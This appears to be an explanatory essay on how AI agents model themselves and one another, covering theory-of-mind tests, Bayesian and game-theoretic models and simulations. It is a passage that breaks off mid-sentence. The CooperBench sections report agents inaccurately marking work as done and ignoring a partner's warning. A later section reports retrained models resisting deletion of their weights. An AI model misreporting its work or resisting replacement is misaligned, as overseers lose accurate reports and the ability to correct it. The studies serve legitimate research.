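# How communicating AI agents come to model themselves and one another, and what this does to cooperation and conflict

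## What it means for a machine to model itself and others

AI systems increasingly work alongside other AI systems, as partners, rivals or something in between, and they do better if they can predict what the others know, want and will do. They often have to predict themselves as well, since making a promise involves predicting one's own behaviour. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the capacity to predict or explain another agent's behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to it. A self-model is information an agent holds about its own states, dispositions or identity and uses to predict or steer itself.

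*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of AI coding agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had one feature to add to the same piece of software. The two worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time, but couldn't see each other's files. In one task, agent A was adding a pattern to recognise a "guid", a kind of identification code, including the curly braces around it. A warned B that if B put the section header and the guid type into its own copy, the two copies would clash on merging. B answered that it would add the complete section, including the header, A's guid type and its own feature. It did, but left the braces out of the guid pattern. The merged program kept B's version and failed the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) uses the same exchange to show an agent acknowledging a concern and going ahead anyway.

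Agent B needed to understand that agent A had already written the guid type, including the braces, and would submit it whatever B did. A needed to predict whether B would treat the warning as a reason to leave the section alone or to write all of it. Each also had to predict its own actions. B said it would include A's type but then wrote something else. In another task, an agent promised to add two parameters and reported both as done with a check mark, but the merged code contained only one. Khatua and colleagues classify this as a broken commitment, though it is also fair to call it a failed self-prediction.

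Neither case is unusual. When the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand, they attributed 42% to wrong expectations about a partner that had clearly stated its plans, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tasks were not the obstacle. Khatua and colleagues later reported that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten of them under the same constraints, while the agents solved three in ten.

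### Language models, agents and instances

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to make the actions that led to reward more likely. Reinforcement learning does not require text, and researchers also use it to train agents from random weights in games and simulated worlds.

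A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps by using tools, memory and messages. In CooperBench, each agent could take up to 100 actions, such as editing a file, running a command or writing to its partner. An incoming message went directly into the text that the receiving model read at its next step. This accumulated text is the model's context. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. Thousands of instances can share the same weights, but they have different information as soon as their contexts differ, and pairs of instances of the same model still misjudged each other in CooperBench.

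### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They said an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states to himself and others". They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to make predictions. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials.

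Premack and Woodruff saw other possible explanations for Sarah's choices. She might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, or imagined herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do. They proposed testing whether her choice depended on who the actor was. If it did, she could not simply be picking what she would do herself.

Bloom and German (2000), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, explain why a test of whether a predictor is tracking someone's belief must use a false belief. Someone who knows that the chocolate is in the basket, and sees a hungry person searching, can predict from the chocolate's location alone that the person will look there. If the person falsely believes the chocolate is somewhere else, the belief and the chocolate's actual location lead to different predictions.

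*Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses a typical false-belief story. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat comes back wanting chocolate, and children are asked where he will look. The right answer is the drawer, because he still believes the chocolate is there. Most three-year-olds name the toy box, where it really is. Children generally start to pass at around four. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes children across the world going from consistently wrong to consistently right, at somewhat different ages. Researchers now test language models with stories of this form too.

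The question about Murat is first-order because it asks what he believes. A second-order question asks what one person believes about another's belief. Suppose that Murat, passing the window, saw Ayla move the chocolate, and that she did not notice him. Later, with both children away, their mother moves it again, to the TV stand. Where does Ayla think Murat will look? A child who answers "the TV stand" gives the chocolate's actual location, which is zero-order reasoning. A child who answers "the toy box" gives the place where Murat believes it is, which is first-order reasoning. The correct answer is "the drawer", because Ayla does not know that Murat saw her. Arslan and colleagues tested 72 children aged five and six this way, and only 17% of the answers were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order, so most of the errors came from children who considered Murat's belief but not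 Ayla's belief about it. Adults have limits too, and Premack and Woodruff estimated that they become uncomfortable at about four levels of nesting.

Researchers disagree about how people model other minds. On one account, people hold something like a set of theories about others. According to simulation theory, they use their own reasoning as if they had the other person's beliefs and desires. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) proposes that a machine with no evidence about a stranger should likewise start from its own thinking. This is reasonable if the stranger is similar to the machine but risky otherwise, and it means that how well an agent models others depends on what it knows about itself.

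### What a self-model may contain

Four different things go under the name of self-knowledge, and an agent could have one without the others.

The simplest form of self-modeling is knowing one's own abilities. An agent that can tell which questions it will get wrong can ask for help or hand the work to a partner. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models are well calibrated about their own answers, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matches how often they are right.

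A model's forecast of its own behaviour counts as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than a forecast based on AI systems in general. For example, a model might correctly predict whether it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested for this across nine evaluations. When models saw the exact test items and predicted their own rates of behaviour, the correlation was 0.24. When they were asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", it was 0.28.

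Introspection, in the strict sense, is a report about an internal state that the state itself helped cause, rather than one based on outside evidence alone. Experimenters test for it by inserting a known concept into a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it notices anything. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a dispute over whether introspection requires a causal link to the state, access that no outsider has, or merely reliable self-description. Good self-prediction does not establish introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions, which need not involve awareness of its own processing.

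Finally, a machine's model of itself includes a view of which other instances count as itself, a question that hardly arises for people. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) lists five things that "I" could refer to when a language model produces it: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Deleting a set of weights destroys an agent that identifies with them, but not one that identifies with a goal that another system still pursues. The models in the study described an identical deployment as themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. Training can change this. The rate was 70% after training on plain statements that "I" means the weights, and zero after training on statements that "I" means this one running process. Which instances a model counts as itself may also affect how agents treat each other. In *Identity, Incentives,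 and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), the model GPT Sol 5.6 could accept its own discontinuation so that a counterpart gained 10,000 credits. It usually accepted less than half the time, but it did so at high rates when the counterpart was its continuation, and also when the counterpart had different weights and similar capabilities. A simple rule that the same weights mean the same self would not predict the second result.

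None of these four settles whether a system is conscious.

### Three standards of evidence

The least demanding evidence is behavioural, meaning that the agent acts as if it had the model. Sarah met this standard, but her case also shows its weakness, since simpler processes can produce the same behaviour. *ToM2Vec* (2026), which gives agents internal tokens meant to encode a partner's reasoning, acknowledges that better teamwork in the cooking game Overcooked might come from cues that merely correlate with what the partner does next. For example, an agent can learn to clear the path to the stove whenever its partner picks up an onion, without representing what the partner wants. To address this, the study questioned the agents directly about the partner's beliefs, desires and actions, which is a better test but still a behavioural one.

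A stricter standard requires that researchers can read the information from inside the agent. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a fact, such as where Murat thinks the chocolate is, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the agent uses it, a limitation that *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) points out in work that locates belief states inside language models.

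The strongest test is to change the information and see whether behaviour changes with it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers isolated internal features that separate entities a model knows from those it does not. Altering these features changed how often the model made up facts. Such interventions need to be specific, because damaging a network changes its behaviour in many ways. If an intervention switches the represented belief from "drawer" to "toy box", the prediction about Murat should switch too, and little else should change. Hao and Ho's retraining is a less precise intervention. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before, while their resistance to other changes changed far less. This is good evidence that self-descriptions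 affect choices, but retraining alters the network broadly and does not show where in the network the self-model is.

### What "emergent" means

Here, a capacity is emergent if nobody built it in or directly rewarded it. Khatua and colleagues use the word this way for the rare pairs of agents that divided roles or negotiated a plan without being prompted to. The clearest cases would come from agents trained from scratch. If such an agent is rewarded only for winning, and its network comes to hold information about what its co-player wants, then the pressure to win produced that capacity.

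A language model's skill at reasoning about its partner is not evidence that dealing with other agents gave rise to that skill, because the model may have learned it from novels and chat logs before it met another agent. Human writing is full of people guessing at one another's intentions, and a model will better predict the next word after "Murat walked over to the" if it tracks what Murat believes. Training on text therefore indirectly rewards something like theory of mind, and supplies countless examples to imitate. A skill learned this way could still be real, and unplanned. Self-description is similarly hard to interpret. *Asymmetric Communication* cites the researcher Jack Lindsey, who notes that models have a playbook for acting like introspective agents whether or not they are.

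### Two games

Many experiments use games simple enough to show how much a player gains by predicting its co-player. Both games below are mixed-motive, meaning the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
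|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the co-player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the co-player defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. In a single round, even a perfect prediction of the co-player's choice does not help a player if that choice is independent of the player's own.

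Repetition changes the calculation because an agent's move can affect how its co-player acts later. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the example of a supplier who provides reliable service now to keep a valuable buyer. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability *p*, and that the co-player cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. Steady cooperation has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting from the start yields 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is therefore at least as good when *p* is one half or more. But defecting is better at any *p* if the co-player always cooperates or always defects, so it is useful for the agent to have a model of how its co-player responds.

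The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In one version, four players each hold 10 tokens and decide how many to put in a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally. Each token contributed returns two to the group but only half a token to the contributor. Players end with 20 tokens each if everyone gives everything, and 10 each if nobody gives. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, the free rider ends with 25 and the others with 15 each. Repetition helps less here than between two players, because a player who stops contributing to punish the free rider also lowers the payoffs of the other two contributors.

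## The mathematics of agents that predict one another

A planning agent works out what to do from what it believes and wants. An observer sees only the agent's actions and has to infer the beliefs and desires behind them. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday morning and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed that the library was open. But he may instead have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book badly enough to try. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he more likely came to use the drop box.

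Since several combinations of belief and desire fit the same walk, the observer has to weigh them. Bayes' rule does this:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the beliefs and desires were before Harold did anything. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable his actions would be if he had those beliefs and desires. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer rescales the products of these two terms so that they add up to one.

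Calculating the likelihood requires a model of how a person plans, given their beliefs and desires. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already described understanding an action as running such a model in reverse to infer the goal from the action. The 2011 model adds beliefs, which can be false and change as the person sees more. It assumes that people usually, but not always, take the action that looks best to them.

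In the experiment, a hungry student crosses a campus that has two parking spots for food trucks. The student can see a Korean truck in one spot, but a building hides the other. The student walks past the Korean truck, finds a Lebanese truck behind the building and turns back. The model infers that the student likes Mexican food best, although there is no Mexican truck on campus. Passing the Korean truck made sense only if the student hoped for something better, and the student would not have turned back if the Lebanese truck had been better. Sixteen people judged what the student wanted and had believed. The model matched their judgements much better than a version in which the student knew where every truck was, and better than a version in which the student's beliefs never changed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger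 and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to infer what the person has seen as well.

### A worked example

The same rule applies to a co-player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent thinks its co-player is equally likely to be a reciprocator or a defector. A reciprocator cooperates 90% of the time as long as the agent has always cooperated, and drops to 10% for good once the agent defects. A defector cooperates 10% of the time whatever the agent does. The agent cooperates, and so does the co-player. The probability that the co-player is a reciprocator is now

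(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Each cooperative move multiplies the odds that the partner is a reciprocator by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1 and then to 81:1, a probability of about 0.99. A defection divides the odds by nine, so if a reciprocator defects by mistake after two cooperative moves, the agent's belief falls back to 0.90.

In a single round the agent should defect at any of these beliefs. Now suppose that the game continues with probability 0.9 after each round, with the payoffs given earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one defects). The expected totals from that point on are:

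| Cooperative moves seen | Belief in a reciprocator | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| One | 0.90 | 24.6 | 16.9 |
| Two | 0.99 | 26.7 | 17.2 |

After the co-player cooperates once, cooperating is clearly the best reply. At even odds, always defecting is slightly better than always cooperating, but the agent can do better than both by cooperating once, then continuing if the co-player cooperated and defecting for good if it didn't. This plan is worth 19.0 because the agent learns which kind of co-player it faces before committing itself. An agent that defects in the first round learns just as much from the co-player's first move but can't use it, because its own defection has already ended a reciprocator's cooperation.

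### When the co-player reasons too

The example works because the co-player is one of two fixed types. If agents A and B instead each run this calculation about the other, B's next move depends on how likely B thinks A is to be a reciprocator, which depends on A's past moves. A can work this out, so if A has cooperated twice, it might put B's belief at 0.99 and expect B to cooperate.

But B may suspect that A is cooperating to win its trust and plans to defect later. If B thinks such an exploiter would cooperate 80% of the time in the early rounds, two cooperative moves by A raise B's belief that A is not an exploiter from 0.50 to only 0.56. So to predict B, A needs to know what B thinks of A's motives. Those motives depend on what A expects B to do, which is what A was trying to work out.

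Bayes' rule is still correct, but it needs a likelihood, and A can't calculate the likelihood of B's moves without solving B's problem, which depends on the likelihood of A's moves. One response is to stop the reasoning after a fixed number of steps, and another is to look for beliefs that stay consistent however far the reasoning goes.

### Interactive POMDPs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) stops the regress of agents modeling one another at a finite depth. It builds on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning by an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. A POMDP specifies the possible states, the actions, how actions change the state, what the agent observes and what rewards it receives. The agent assigns a probability to each state and updates these probabilities after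 every action and observation.

Their example is a game with two doors. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door with a prize behind it and loses 100 if it opens the door with a tiger behind it. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and identifies the tiger's side with 85% accuracy. An agent that plans one step ahead should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl from the left makes it 85% sure, so it listens again. A second growl from the left makes it 97% sure, and it opens the door on the right.

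Suppose a second agent can also listen or open doors. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger's position becomes random again, so earlier growls become worthless. The agents can hear doors creak, but not perfectly. A POMDP can treat the other agent only as noise, for example by assuming a fixed 10% chance that it opens each door. This ignores that the other agent is also listening to growls and will probably open a door after hearing two growls from the same side.

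In an interactive POMDP, the agent instead has beliefs about the physical state and the other agent's model together. The model can be very simple, such as one in which the other agent picks every action with equal probability. It can also attribute a mind to the other agent, with its own beliefs, abilities, quality of hearing and rewards. A nested belief might then give 60% to the possibility that the tiger is on the left and the other agent is fairly sure of this and expects me to keep listening. After each round, the agent updates such beliefs in four steps:

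1. For each model of the other agent that it considers possible, it solves that model's planning problem to find what the other agent would have done.
2. It combines this action with its own to predict how the physical state changed.
3. It gives more weight to the combinations that fit what it observed.
4. For each thing that the other agent may have observed, it updates the other agent's belief as that agent would.

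The regress enters the calculation at the last step, because updating the other agent's belief is itself a four-step update. If that agent has a model of the first agent, its update contains another. When the nesting has no limit, a computer can in general only approximate the result.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore built the beliefs up in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the tiger and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the tiger and about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent also considers level-1 agents, and so on. The calculation always ends because each level refers only to lower ones. But an agent can fail to predict a co-player more sophisticated than those it considers. An agent without this limitation would have to model another agent's model of itself, a difficulty Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting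 problem, which both concern the limits of systems that refer to themselves.

Even with finite nesting, planning takes a lot of computation. If the agent considers *M* models at each level, planning at level *l* means solving on the order of *M* to the power *l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about a thousand at level 3 and a hundred thousand at level 5. Solving even one POMDP is hard. With a fixed number of rounds it is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems that hard. With an unlimited horizon, no algorithm can solve every case.

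*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) identifies three reasons these models are hard to compute. Beliefs about beliefs can have an enormous or even infinite number of dimensions, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and nesting makes both problems worse. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation needed for beliefs by tracking a random sample of them at each level. Sampling beliefs doesn't slow the growth in the number of plans, but another technique in the same paper eases that problem substantially without fully solving it.

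### The grain of truth problem

The hierarchy has another flaw that more computing power would not remove. An agent at any level considers only co-players at lower levels, so it rules out those as sophisticated as itself. When two level-2 agents meet, for example, each wrongly assumes that the other is at level 1 or below.

Bayes' rule can't recover from a prior of zero, because zero times any likelihood is still zero, however strong the evidence. But any positive prior is enough for an agent to learn eventually. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a known bound on how much an agent's initial ignorance can add to its prediction error. If the agent gives the truth a prior of *w*, its expected total error is at most log₂(1/*w*) bits more than that of an agent that knew the truth from the start. For a prior of one in a thousand, this is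 about ten bits, no matter how long the game lasts.

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game will come to predict each other accurately if each gives some positive weight to the strategies the others actually use and always plays the best reply to its beliefs. Their play will then approach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Kalai and Lehrer called the positive weight a grain of truth.

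This condition is very hard to meet, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small case in which it holds. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also a strategy of this form, so the strategies each player considers include the one the other actually uses. The players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

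The list could also include tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player who may be facing tit-for-tat can defect once and then win back cooperation. This may now be its best reply, but no strategy on the list does it. Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding each new best reply to the list never ends. Once player 2 considers player 1's new strategy possible, player 2's beliefs change and so does its best reply, which may not be on player 1's list. Adding that reply changes player 1's best reply, and so on. The players need a list that already contains the best replies to the strategies on it. But a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the things it predicts, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

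### A solution with an oracle

Leike and colleagues found such a list by giving the agents access to an oracle, an imaginary black box that answers questions which may be beyond any ordinary program. Their oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where the program may itself consult the oracle.

This can lead to a version of the liar paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. If it gives each answer half the time, the program produces each output with probability one half. Neither output is then more likely, so neither answer is a mistake. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proved that a single oracle can be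 consistent in this way for all programs.

With this oracle, a Bayesian agent can consider every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. These include all ordinary computable strategies, and also the agent's own best reply, because the agent is itself such a program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, explains that such an agent therefore has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

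The solution is limited because no program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that one such oracle is "limit computable", which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that gets as close as one likes to the right answer. But the program can't compute how close each guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this result beyond programs that output only zeros and ones.

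A grain of truth also doesn't guarantee good decisions when the agents have to learn the rules of the game as well as each other's strategies. An agent that believes a move would do permanent damage never tries it, so it never finds out whether the belief is true. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. They proved that when all the agents do this, they approach a Nash equilibrium even in unknown environments. However, an agent that explores at random will sometimes try a move that does cause permanent damage.

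### Why an agent must predict itself

In all of this work, the agent stands outside the world it predicts. It has beliefs about the environment and chooses its actions separately. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent "decoupled" and argue that this model is wrong when others are predicting the agent. Agent B's behaviour depends on what B expects agent A to do, so an accurate model of B contains a model of A. To predict the world it lives in, A therefore has to predict itself as part of that world.

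Their embedded agent therefore has beliefs about whole "universes", each a hypothesis about everything that will happen, including the agent's own actions. The agent averages its beliefs over all the universes it considers possible to predict its own next action and what it will observe after each action. The prediction of its own next action is its self-model.

The main change is that an embedded agent updates its beliefs about the world when it acts, whereas a decoupled agent does so only when it observes something. The embedded agent's action is evidence because it is more likely in some universes than in others. If the agent thinks the co-player probably runs the same program, its own action is also evidence of what the co-player will do. No signal passes between them, and the agent only learns which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues expect such similarities to be common, because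 AI agents may come from the same base model or arrive independently at the same solution to a problem.

They use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the co-player is an exact copy and will make the same move, and let *c* be the probability that a stranger would cooperate. The expected payoffs in a single round are:

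- Cooperate: 2*q* + (1 − *q*) × 2*c*
- Defect: *q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 + 2*c*)

The difference is 2*q* − 1, so the agent cooperates whenever it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy, regardless of how strangers behave. Being a copy in this sense takes more than having the same weights. The two CooperBench agents could run on the same model, but they had different tasks and contexts, so there was no reason to expect them to make identical moves.

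This way of choosing is controversial. Classical game theory recommends defection, because defecting scores one point more whatever the co-player does, and the agent's choice has no causal effect on the copy. Meulemans and colleagues reply that treating a choice as an outside intervention makes sense only if the agent is outside the system. They argue that an agent that is part of the world discards evidence if it ignores what its own choice reveals.

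### Learning that the other is a copy

The agents don't need to know from the start that they are identical. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated version in which two identical agents care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation doesn't affect their choices. Each agent initially assigns some probability to the other being a copy, rather than a stranger with a randomly drawn strategy. If that probability is below one half, both defect. But each then sees that the other made the same move, which is evidence that the other is a copy, because a stranger might have moved differently. Each further round of matching moves adds to this evidence.

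Suppose the agents are initially 20% sure that they face copies, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that 20% of strangers would have defected in all of the first three rounds. After three rounds of mutual defection, the odds have risen fivefold, to 5 to 4. The agents are now 56% sure that they face copies, and they cooperate from the fourth round on. If instead a third of strangers would defect forever, the odds can never rise more than threefold, to 3 to 4, so the agents stay below 50% and never cooperate. The same reasoning can therefore lead to permanent cooperation or permanent defection, depending on the agents' prior beliefs.

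Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high prior on similarity because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of the same complexity. They prove that an ideal prior that favours simple hypotheses always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the rest of the world. But the proof doesn't establish how high the prior on similarity should be for a particular co-player, and the outcome in the example above depends on that value.

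Cuzzolin draws a similar idea from psychology, proposing that a machine should start by simulating a stranger with its own thinking. This amounts to a high prior on similarity, and Cuzzolin also requires the machine to keep updating its models with experience. Embedded agents do both, and the copy example shows exactly how much evidence it takes to change their beliefs. They fit less well with Cuzzolin's requirement that a machine with a theory of mind should explain behaviour as well as predict it. The food-truck model explains the student's behaviour by what the student wanted and believed. An embedded agent's hypotheses are whole programs, and a program can predict a co-player perfectly without containing anything that corresponds to a belief or a desire.

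### The equilibrium that follows

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if embedded agents have a grain of truth, their play approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent plays the best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others, and nothing that happens contradicts these beliefs. Mutual cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium, though it is never a Nash equilibrium. If the agents see no link between their own strategy and anyone else's, the result is the same as Kalai and Lehrer's.

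The weak point is that agents never test their beliefs about the results of actions they don't take. An agent that always cooperates with another cooperator may believe that the other would defect as soon as it did, and never find out whether this is true. The problem becomes severe when the agents also have to learn what their rewards are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of fixed strategies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent may, for instance, believe that any change in its behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, and so never change. Unless the agents explore in some way, the theory doesn't rule out any stable pattern of behaviour.

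In another example, a decoupled agent also ends up cooperating, because it falsely believes that its environment copies its moves. Its co-player is in fact a separate agent that moves at the same time. Someone who saw only the moves couldn't tell whether an agent took its choice as evidence about a similar agent or wrongly thought that it caused the other's move.

### What the self-model is for

The ideal embedded agent compares all possible plans for the rest of its life and picks the best. It doesn't use its self-model for this, because it has no need to predict which plan it will follow. An agent with limited computing power can't compare every plan. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that compares only its possible next actions and uses its self-model to predict what it will do afterward. For each action, it estimates what it would gain if it then behaved as predicted.

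As this agent learns, it comes to model itself as looking one step ahead before acting. Looking one step ahead with that self-model is like looking two steps ahead, and the effective horizon keeps growing. The agent also comes to expect that it and its co-players will go on learning. The proof that such an agent ends up planning as well as the ideal one depends on a technical condition, but Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition fails for the very general priors they favour. The result does hold if the agent explicitly looks further ahead over time.

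### Assumptions that real systems break

Meulemans and colleagues liken embedded agents to language models, which also predict their own actions and observations as parts of one sequence. A trained network predicts directly, without working through what each agent thinks the other thinks. When it reasons step by step about what a co-player expects, it uses more computation to get closer to the prediction an ideal reasoner would make immediately, but it gains no new information.

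The theorems don't apply to neural networks. The ideal agents are incomputable and update their beliefs exactly over one unbroken lifetime, whereas developers train neural networks by making small adjustments on large batches of separate examples. Meulemans and colleagues say any practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open whether its predictions would then become slightly worse or fail altogether.

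All the agents in the theory also share the same oracle. Its answers take into account how every agent will respond to every other, so the agents' predictions of one another are consistent before they meet. Agents trained separately by different developers have no shared oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues leave the question of how they could reach consistent predictions to future work.

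## When modelling others pays, and when it does harm

Nested models of a co-player take a lot of computation, so evolution or training should favour them only where the benefit of better predictions outweighs the extra computation. Researchers usually study this by building models of different depths into simulated agents and comparing how the agents fare. These simulations can show when modelling another agent helps, but they can't show that a learning system would develop such a model by itself, because the designers supplied it.

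### What each further order gains

Rock-paper-scissors shows why reasoning more deeply about an opponent can help in a contest. Suppose Ann has mostly played rock. A zero-order opponent only counts past moves, so it plays paper. If Ann reasons at first order, she expects paper and plays scissors. A second-order opponent expects her scissors and plays rock. Each player wins by thinking exactly one step further than the other. Thinking more deeply than that helps only if the player also works out how deeply the other thinks.

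Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated agents of orders zero to four, each assuming its opponent was less sophisticated. In a game of hide-and-seek, where one player's gain is the other's loss, higher-order agents beat lower-order ones. The zero-order agent almost always mispredicted a first-order agent's next move. But the winner gained less as the gap in order grew. A fourth-order agent has to consider more kinds of opponent than a first-order agent, so it predicts a simple opponent less accurately from the same moves.

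The results were different in a coordination game, where both players gain by making matching choices but each prefers a different match. Two zero-order agents failed to coordinate, and so did two first-order agents. Unequal pairs did well, and no agent gained from going beyond second order. Two second-order agents coordinated because each wrongly assumed that its partner was shallower. Usually one settled on "zero-order" and the other on "first-order", so they behaved like an unequal pair and coordinated even though neither had a grain of truth about the other.

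Devaine and colleagues also let the agents reproduce according to their payoffs. In competitive games, the orders died out from the lowest up until only the deepest was left, while in coordination games a stable mixture of first- and second-order agents survived. Limited depth can therefore survive even if deeper thought carries no biological penalty. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, found that limited reasoning also evolves in the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Their result requires that agents sometimes reason incorrectly and that later gains tempt them to continue.

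Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij compared competition, cooperation and negotiation in a series of simulations. According to Berends (2024), in *The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population*, theory of mind helped in all three settings, higher orders helped most in negotiation, and each further order typically added less in strategic games. In negotiation, however, first-order agents earned less than zero-order ones because they tried to reach a cooperative solution. Second-order agents earned the most and also raised their partners' earnings, although they were only trying to maximise their own. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, cites a later study by the same group in which higher-order reasoning helped in unpredictable negotiations and did harm in simpler ones.

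### When thinking takes too long

These negotiations were all between two parties. Berends, whom de Weerd and Verbrugge supervised, tested whether the advantage carries over to a population. Sixty agents, twenty each of orders zero, one and two, moved around an arena and traded four resources. Each agent had a steady supply of one resource and needed at least two units of all four at regular checks. An agent that fell short died, and a copy of a random survivor replaced it. The copy had a 2% chance of receiving a random order instead of the survivor's.

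First-order agents made the most rewarding trades, and zero-order agents earned less than their partners. Yet most runs of the first experiment ended with only zero-order agents alive, and no other order ever survived alone. Higher-order agents bargained for too long. At a medium learning speed, two zero-order agents took 7.6 rounds on average, while a first-order agent that opened talks with a second-order one took 13.6. In many of these talks no deal could have helped both sides, so it was best to give up quickly. In a second experiment the agents remembered past partners, which shortened the talks and helped the higher-order agents survive a little more often.

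Some of this is due to the design. Deeper agents began each negotiation fully confident in their model of the partner and lowered that confidence slowly, so they often repeated offers that the partner had just rejected. They also seemed to survive better in a few trial runs with 30 agents instead of 60. Berends shows convincingly that slow reasoning can cancel out the gains from better deals. Whether it usually does in groups probably depends on how much time agents have and how often a deal is possible.

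### An agent that cooperates with its own kind

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, describe a population in which theory of mind does win. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, cares about others to the extent that it believes they are Bayesian Reciprocators too:

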